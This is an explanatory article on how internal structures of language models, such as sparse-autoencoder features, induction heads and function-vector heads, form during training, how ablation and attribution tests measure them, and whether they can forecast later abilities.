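# How internal features of language models develop during training and whether they predict later capabilities

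## Features, circuits, checkpoints and ablation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that determine what it computes. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them after each batch of text to improve the predictions. The model's abilities develop through this process, some gradually and some within a short stretch of training, without anyone programming them individually.

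Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that most of this research treats the trained model as static. A smaller branch compares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to track how particular internal structures form, change or vanish. One practical reason to do this is that inspecting checkpoints might help predict an ability, if the structures behind it form before it shows up in tests. So far the evidence comes mostly from small open models and simple tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

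### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia-1B, a model that many of these studies use), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read the running vector at a token position and add their output to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its content is a plain sum:

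residual stream after layer L = token embedding + Σ (attention output + MLP output), over layers 1 to L

Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. What a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one component's contribution, leave the other terms unchanged, and let the later layers compute on the altered vector.

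An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Heads are the components that carry information from one token position to another. At position i, a head adds

O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and j runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ sum to one and set how much the head draws on each position. The matrix V determines what it reads there, and the matrix O determines how it writes the result. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of position and the choice of content are separate matters. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head at "cabinet" that puts most of its attention weight on "keys" can copy the subject's plural number to the place where the model must predict "are".

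An MLP works on one position at a time, and its units are neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative values into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by the function's output and adds it to the stream. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, or 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons in total.

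A circuit is a set of connected components (heads, neurons or features) that together carry out one behaviour. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) describe the minimum that a circuit for subject-verb agreement must do. It must register whether the subject is singular or plural, move that information to the position before the verb, and raise the probability of the matching verb form at that position.

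### Why one neuron serves several features

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes individual neurons inconvenient units of study, so much of the work looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun. The direction usually involves many neurons, and the feature's strength at a token is the dot product of the direction and the model's activity at that token.

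The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with small networks trained on artificial data. A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model that uses these extra directions must spread each feature over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

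Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Suppose two feature directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.1. When the first feature is present with strength 5, a reading along the second direction gives 0.5 even though the second feature is absent. A neuron that ignores readings below some threshold can filter this out, and *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that such nonlinear filtering makes the compression workable. The compression works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most text, because few features are then active together and the false readings seldom add up to a large one.

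Superposition in full-sized language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Some properties also have a shape that a single direction cannot capture, such as a curve or a set of several dimensions. Defining a feature as a single direction is therefore a working assumption, and it is built into the most common tool for finding features.

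### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activity vector h at one place (often the residual stream after a middle layer), and train the SAE on those recordings. It has two halves:

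encoder: z = σ(E·h + b)

decoder: ĥ = D·z + c

The encoder turns h into a longer list z with one entry per feature. E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds h from z. Each column of the matrix D is the output direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. The vector c is a constant offset. With a dictionary eight times as wide as Pythia-1B's residual stream, z would have 16,384 entries.

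Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of the entries' sizes penalises activity in the dictionary, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more direct penalty, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With the sum, the SAE could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that are present. A variant called the Top-k SAE avoids this by keeping only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

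The loss does not depend on what a feature means. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and describing what they have in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) obtained many interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer, and later groups have applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

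Features are also hard to compare across checkpoints because the directions a model uses move as its parameters change. An SAE trained on one checkpoint reconstructs another's activations less well, and feature 512 in one dictionary need not match feature 512 in the next. One remedy is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once so that each feature has the same number in all of them.

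### The public checkpoint suites

This research depends on developers publishing intermediate checkpoints, and researchers use the Pythia suite most. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same copy saw the same text in the same order, and the accompanying software reconstructs which text came at which step.

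Each Pythia training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The first eleven checkpoints therefore fall within roughly the first billion tokens, and the later ones are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

Studies often sample the later part of training even more sparsely to save computing time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, and 12 from the remaining 93% of training. The last eight are roughly 14,000 steps, or 29 billion tokens, apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly studies a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, taking nine of its 17 checkpoints from the first 84 billion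 tokens of a run of about 6.1 trillion. This is sensible if most structures form early, but a structure that formed and dissolved late in training could fall between two checkpoints and be missed.

OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, has longer runs. Its first release included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024), but lacked Pythia's cluster of checkpoints in the first 512 steps. A later release covers the early training of OLMo-2 1B with 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this release. The checkpoints for BLOOM, a multilingual model from the research collaboration BigScience, are much sparser. The model card, BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), lists eight, at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and then every 100,000 steps up to 600,000.

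*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a model of about one billion parameters from each of three suites: Pythia to time the early appearance of linguistic features, OLMo to see whether features last through longer training, and BLOOM to study features shared by several languages. In all such work, an emergence time (the first checkpoint at which performance on a task passes a fixed threshold) can be no more exact than the gap between checkpoints. The first checkpoint of Apertus-8B, another model in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, comes at 210 billion tokens, by which point a Pythia run would be 70% complete.

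Model size is also a limit. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly on its tasks. The models that take the least compute to analyze therefore have the fewest abilities to explain. A single training run may also have quirks, so Yao and colleagues examined ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

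### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Looking at a feature's activity can show that the model holds some piece of information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual, and its effect is the difference in some score:

effect = score of the untouched model − score with the component's activity replaced

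Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for a component's output. Zero ablation substitutes zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts, which removes whatever was specific to the current sentence but keeps what is typical. The two methods can give very different results. If a component adds the same vector to the residual stream for every sentence, zero ablation removes that vector and may ruin the prediction, while mean ablation replaces the vector with itself and changes nothing.

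Activation swapping, which many papers call activation patching, uses a pair of sentences that differ in one respect. Yao and colleagues pair "The key to the cabinet" (the base sentence) with "The keys to the cabinet" (the source sentence). They run the model on the base sentence but replace one component's activity with the activity it had on the source sentence.

For a score they use the agreement gap, the logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are", or the same ratio for another pair of verb forms, averaged over many sentence pairs. The gap should be positive after a singular subject and negative after a plural one. Write G(base) and G(source) for the gaps of the untouched model on the two kinds of sentence. Write G(averaged) for the gap on base sentences after mean ablation of the component, and G(swapped) for the gap on base sentences after a swap. Then:

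necessity = [G(base) − G(averaged)] / G(base)

sufficiency, by swapping the component in = [G(base) − G(swapped)] / [G(base) − G(source)]

A necessity of 100% means the preference for the correct verb disappears without the component. A swap-in sufficiency of 100% means changing the component alone moves the prediction as far as changing the sentence's subject would.

Other researchers use the word sufficiency for a different test, which keeps the component and ablates everything else. With G(alone) for the gap that remains:

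sufficiency, by keeping only the component = G(alone) / G(base)

Barez and colleagues give this keep-only formula in their proposed evaluation standard, but an appendix to the same survey describes a swap as the way to test sufficiency. Earlier circuit papers often call the keep-only test "faithfulness". Yao and colleagues avoided the test because "everything else" is hard to define for a single head or neuron.

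An example with invented numbers shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. In this example, one attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position before the verb.

| Intervention | Agreement gap | Score for the head |
|---|---|---|
| None, singular subject (base) | +4.0 | |
| None, plural subject (source) | −4.0 | |
| Replace the head's activity with its average | +1.2 | necessity (4.0 − 1.2) / 4.0 = 70% |
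| Give the head its activity from the plural sentence | −2.4 | swap-in sufficiency (4.0 + 2.4) / 8.0 = 80% |
| Keep the head, replace everything else with averages | +0.6 | keep-only sufficiency 0.6 / 4.0 = 15% |

A gap of +4.0 makes "is" about 55 times as probable as "are". Mean ablation of the head cuts that ratio to about 3.3. The model still picks the right verb, so a test that counted only correct answers would show no damage, even though the gap has shrunk by 70%. After the swap, "are" becomes about 11 times as probable as "is" despite the singular subject, so by this test the head controls most of the choice.

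The head looks nearly useless in the keep-only test because the neurons that prepare the number information at the subject no longer respond to the sentence, and neither do the neurons that turn the head's output into a preference for one verb. A component in the middle of a chain will tend to do well when the rest of the chain is intact and badly on its own. Both results are valid, but "80% sufficient" and "15% sufficient" describe the same head, so a percentage means little until the reader knows which test produced it. For both necessity and sufficiency, Barez and colleagues recommend also running the same test on random, equally sized sets of components.

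### Attribution scores

Ablating every neuron of Pythia-1B one at a time would take about 131,000 runs of the model for each sentence, and a dictionary of features can be just as long. An attribution score is a cheaper estimate of what an ablation would do. It rests on the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a component's activity changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, yields the gradient for every component at once. Ge and colleagues use two versions for features:

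single sentence: attribution = activity × gradient

sentence pair: attribution = (activity on the base sentence − activity on the source sentence) × gradient

The single-sentence version estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero, and the paired version estimates the effect of swapping in its activity from the other sentence. Suppose a feature has activity 3.0 on the singular sentence and 0.5 on the plural one, and the agreement gap rises by 0.4 for each unit of activity. The paired attribution predicts that the swap would lower the gap by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. The real drop might be 0.6 or 1.5, because the estimate assumes the network is linear, while a gradient describes only small changes. Yao and colleagues therefore use attribution as a "hypothesis generator". They rank neurons by a refined version of the score, then test the top-ranked ones with real interventions. A study that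 stops at the ranking has weaker evidence, though how much an actual ablation proves is also disputed.

### Three questions about a feature and an ability

Ablating a feature tests only whether the feature matters to behaviour at the checkpoint where the researcher performs the ablation. Suppose a feature forms early in training, an ability appears later, and ablating the feature in the finished model damages the ability. This result does not show that the feature produced the ability, or that anyone who had noticed the feature in time could have predicted it.

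Only a change to training can directly test whether the feature's formation caused the later ability. Barez and colleagues describe one design, the forked run, in which researchers start two or more continuations from the same checkpoint and vary a single factor. Here, that factor would be an intervention that blocks the feature, delays it or supplies it early. The result could differ from the ablation result in either direction. A structure might help a circuit form and then fall out of use, in which case ablating it at the end of training would have no effect. Or a trained model might depend heavily on a feature even though it would have developed the same ability another way if researchers had blocked the feature during training.

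A feature can help forecast an ability without causing it. Both might follow from the same patterns in the training text, and the feature would still be a useful sign if it appeared sooner. A structure that does cause an ability cannot be used to forecast it if both first appear between one checkpoint and the next. A forecast's usefulness depends on its lead time, meaning how long before the ability appears the forecast is made, and on how often such forecasts turn out wrong.

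Evidence on forecasting is the scarcest of the three. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all demonstrations of early internal signs are retrospective. Researchers analyze the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and compute that measure on earlier checkpoints. Someone observing the model mid-training would not have had the finished mechanism, and would not have known which of tens of thousands of features to watch. The retrospective method also starts from abilities that did appear, so it leaves out features that formed in the same way but led to no new ability. A fair test would fix the measure, the threshold and the predicted ability before anyone looked at the later checkpoints, and would count false alarms as well as successes.

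## Induction heads and the start of in-context learning

The best-known circuit that forms during training centres on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of the text in its context to improve its predictions without any change to its parameters. They called their evidence preliminary and partly indirect. Later studies support much of their account of copying, but have found that another kind of head matters more when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

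### How two heads copy a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the words "river seven lamp cloud" and, later, "river" again. "Seven" is a reasonable prediction for the next word, even if the phrase never appeared in the training data. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that a pair of attention heads can produce this prediction in two-layer models without MLPs.

A head sets its attention weights by comparing vectors. It computes a query qᵢ from the residual stream at the current position and a key kⱼ at each position it can draw on. Leaving aside a scaling constant,

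Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

so most of the weight goes to positions whose keys match the query. In the example:

1. At "seven", a previous-token head puts its weight on "river". It adds to the residual stream at "seven" a record that the preceding word was "river".
2. At the second "river", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record. Most of its weight therefore goes to "seven".
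3. The induction head copies the identity of "seven" to the current position, which raises the probability of "seven" as the next word.

After "seven", the same steps predict "lamp", so the two heads can reproduce a passage of any length. The induction head depends heavily on the previous-token head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both of a model's previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

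Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Because the tokens are random, a model cannot rely on familiar phrases. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. A separate copying score measures whether the head's output favours the token it attends to. An induction head must score highly on both.

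### An abrupt change early in training

The study followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, some without MLPs, and 200 checkpoints each over about 10 billion tokens. The "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. To measure in-context learning, the authors compared the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) early and late in a text:

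token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

They called this the "in-context learning score" and subtracted in the opposite order. The name used here comes from later work and is more exact, because the measure does not involve any particular task.

Early in training, the loss at position 500 was less than 0.15 nats lower than at position 50 (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that difference, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also fell faster for a short stretch, which produced a bump, the only part of the loss curve that was not convex. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump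 and gained little in-context learning.

Individual predictions changed in ways consistent with copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the name "Dursley" when it recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" before.

This co-occurrence is the first of the paper's six arguments, and it held across many models and on a second training dataset. It does not establish that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might instead learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. Because the heads form at about the same time as the improvement, they also give almost no advance warning of it, so a useful forecast would have to predict when the heads will form.

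### Moving the transition with a change of architecture

A better test is to change the conditions for induction heads to form and see whether in-context learning changes too. An induction head needs a key that depends on the preceding token. In the text "river seven", the first-layer key at "seven" depends only on "seven", because no earlier head has brought in information about "river". A standard transformer therefore needs two layers for induction.

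Olsson and colleagues removed that obstacle with "smeared keys". For each head they added one trainable number α and mixed the key at each position with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here σ turns α into a number between 0 and 1. If training drives σ(α) close to zero, the key at "seven" is nearly the key of "river". A single head can then match the second "river" to that key and copy "seven", without a previous-token head.

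With this change, one-layer models went through the transition and acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified versions trained alongside them. This is strong evidence that the lack of easy access to the preceding token had been holding the improvement back. It is weaker evidence about induction heads specifically, since smeared keys could help any circuit that uses the preceding token. The experiment covered only one- and two-layer models, and the paper concludes that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain, though larger models might have others.

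### Removing heads from small models

The authors considered ablation their strongest evidence. They ran each small model once and recorded all its attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head fixed to its recorded weights. Repeating this for every head at many checkpoints took more than 50,000 ablations.

In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference. The paper's explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from context. Damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for context to contribute, so the difference grows even though the model has become worse.

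Because these ablations freeze the attention weights, they measure what a head passes on directly and can miss its effect on where other heads attend. A previous-token head, for example, works by changing where the induction head attends, and that contribution remains when the previous-token head is removed. Removing one head at a time also understates the importance of heads with close duplicates.

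Models without MLPs suit this test because their output is nearly a sum of separate contributions from the heads. The only other term depends on the current token alone, so it cannot carry information from earlier in the text. In models with MLPs, the effect of one head can depend on several others, and the paper calls the ablation evidence for these models only suggestive of a primary role for induction heads in in-context learning.

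In an outside replication included in the paper as a comment, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely real heads follow the simple description. He replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones in two-layer models without MLPs. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two consecutive tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

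### The weaker case for large models

The other three arguments are meant to extend the conclusion to larger models. One relies on examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. Given a sentence in English, French and German, a head that passed the random-token test also attended to the word that should come next in translation. Another head handled lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples cannot establish how much of the model's in-context learning comes from them.

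The next argument comes from how induction heads work. A head that finds earlier matches for the current token and copies what followed must help on repetitive text, and the same operation could match meanings if earlier layers supply them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the basic mechanism in a minimal transformer, where an induction head still emerged, slightly sooner than usual, when training could adjust only three parameters. The last argument is that the measured curves look much alike from the smallest models with two or more layers to the largest, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same.

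Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence by its strongest argument in each case:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, without MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for the full-scale models, partly because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. An apparent coincidence in timing is also weaker evidence with about 15 checkpoints than with 200. The researchers were more confident that induction heads explained the gain in in-context learning during the transition than at the end of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens could stay steady while the mechanism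 behind it changes, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and a further reduction of 0.4 nats becomes harder to achieve.

### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task. After "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". The model cannot get this answer by copying, because "Cairo" is not in the prompt.

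Todd and colleagues (2024) found heads that carry a summary of the task from the examples to the place where the model must answer. The summary is called a function vector, and the heads are called function-vector heads. Researchers compute a function vector by averaging each head's output over many prompts for the same task and adding the averages together. The vector can replace the examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector to Gemma 2-2B raised accuracy on an "ABA" pattern from 1% to 86% with no examples in the prompt. The experimenters had to multiply the vector by 25 first, but random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%.

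Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To compute a head's function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Yet in most models the top function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

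Because of this correlation, removing the strongest induction heads also removes heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and spared the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads. They applied mean ablation to 1–20% of all heads and tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

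The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure. They had acknowledged that "in-context learning" can mean few-shot learning but chose the broader meaning, assuming that the two go together on average.

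The exclusion rule somewhat favours function-vector heads in the comparison. If one head does both jobs, sparing it leaves part of the induction mechanism intact. The result supports the limited conclusion that induction heads with little function-vector activity contribute little to few-shot accuracy in these larger models.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models built to a three-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and one ran a single block twice in each pass. In all three, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard model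 did, even for few-shot tasks.

Other kinds of head may also be involved. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high. It identifies heads that pass on the "+1" through a structure resembling induction, and none of them were function-vector heads.

### Whether function-vector heads start out as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also traced the heads through eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many heads that finished as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

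Yin and Steinhardt offered two explanations. Induction heads might be an early version of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that training later replaces with a better one. Or the heads might combine induction with something else, so that their induction score falls as they take on other functions. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with little induction activity still seriously harms performance. They leaned towards the first but called it a conjecture.

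Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed, well before function-vector heads were clearly measurable. Either induction heads supported the early gains, or function-vector heads were already contributing, but the scores and eight checkpoints did not reveal it. Ablations of the finished model cannot show which explanation is right.

A falling induction score alone does not show that a head is becoming a function-vector head. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head at ten checkpoints in each of three models: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which has one billion active parameters. Of the heads in the first or final induction circuit of each model, only about a third were in both. In OLMo-1B this was because heads joined later, but in Pythia-1B and OLMoE some strong early heads dropped out.

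Removing Pythia's departing heads when the circuit first formed cut accuracy on a synthetic copying task by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no harmful effect. By then they had turned into attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token of the text. In OLMoE, removing one head that had lost its induction pattern still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. That head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which also helps with copying. Xu did not measure function-vector scores. A head that carries task information might also attend mostly to the first token when it processes random text, so some of these sinks could be function-vector heads on other inputs.

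### Learning from examples with less copying

Weakening the induction transition during training tests more directly whether few-shot learning needs it. Researchers have clamped parts of the circuit as it forms in models trained on small synthetic tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead changed the training signal for one-billion-parameter models with the Pythia design. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss and removed most of the reward for copying.

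At step 5,000, the HAPAX model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens HAPAX ignored. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% during training. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually.

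HAPAX still developed few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers do not have to come from the prompt, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the experimenters excluded such prompts, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and the two models began to improve at similar points in training. Function-vector heads also formed in HAPAX and remained important for these tasks. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

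In the same experiment, the ordinary model's token-loss difference rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. The sudden rise disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. It therefore seems to reflect mostly copying, and is a poor marker of when few-shot learning starts on tasks like these.

This makes it unlikely that few-shot learning depends on a sharp induction transition, at least at this scale and on tasks where both models were often wrong. But HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it, and some prefix-matching heads remained, so a modest amount of induction early in training could still have helped function-vector heads form.

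## Forecasting when induction heads will form

Induction heads give almost no warning of the ability to copy repeated text, so a forecast has to use something available earlier. Researchers have tried the settings of the training run, which they know before the first step, and the previous-token head, which the induction head depends on.

### Formation time from batch size and context length

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters under many different settings, each on a billion tokens. They added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve. The first bend, where the score starts to climb, counts as the formation time. One equation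 describes the 35 models in which the heads formed:

formation step = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and C is the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps to formation by 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35%. Each step then covers twice as many tokens, though, so the model has read more text by the time the heads form:

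tokens at formation = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. With Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences and context length of 2,048 tokens, the equation puts their formation at roughly step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens, for every model in the suite.

Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this was measured on the same 35 models used to fit the equation's constants. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 28 models and tested it on the other seven, in five splits, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. The correlation can also be high despite sizeable errors on individual models, because the predictions range from about 12 million to about 800 million tokens, and an error of a third is small compared with that range.

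The training text can also determine whether induction heads form at all. The researchers varied two statistics in artificial text built from real word-pair counts. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is how often such a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads never formed at 10% reliability, however frequent the repeats. At 10% frequency, they formed once reliability reached 30%. In natural text, a larger share of passages with repeated pairs made the score rise faster after the heads formed, but did not significantly change when the rise began.

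A longer context may not always make induction heads form earlier. In the minimal transformer of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, a longer context delayed induction. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context supplies more tokens and more repeats per step but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. They saw hints of later formation at their largest context sizes, so the equation could fail for models trained on much longer sequences.

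Even where the equation holds, it predicts the same formation step for runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting parameters, because neither B nor C depends on the seed. Aoyama and colleagues ran six configurations with three seeds each and found standard deviations of roughly 2% to 16% of the formation time. To predict this variation, a forecaster has to look at the run itself.

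### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when induction heads would form in 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models were trained on a synthetic language in which each token depends on the one before it, and some passages repeat later in the same sequence. The distance between a passage and its repeat varied, so a model could not succeed by copying from a fixed number of tokens back. Howe had found in a trial run that an earlier design allowed this shortcut.

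Howe measured the ability by copy advantage, the gain in predicting random tokens when their sequence repeats. Howe counted the ability as present once the advantage reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means that the correct token was typically about seven times as probable when the sequence repeated. The alarm used an internal measurement and went off when any head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10, meaning that about a tenth of its attention went to the preceding token.

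The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier (range 825 to 1,125). The order of the alarms across seeds closely matched the order in which the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995).

Howe compared this with a rule based on the training loss. Howe searched for the rule's best threshold with the outcomes already known, which gave the rule an advantage. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps after the ability had appeared.

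The tie shows why a rule needs more than a high correlation to be a forecast. Learning to copy lowers the loss, so the loss may cross a threshold because the model is already learning to copy. A rule that waited for the ability to appear and then reported the current step would have a perfect rank correlation but no lead. Before running the comparison, Howe had registered rank correlation as its only measure, so the previous-token head failed to beat the loss on the registered test. Howe reported the failure and from then on scored every rule on both correlation and lead.

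The same confusion arises when researchers monitor a finished model. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that signal when a model's output falls into a repetitive loop. On one Mistral model, the alarms caught 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun.

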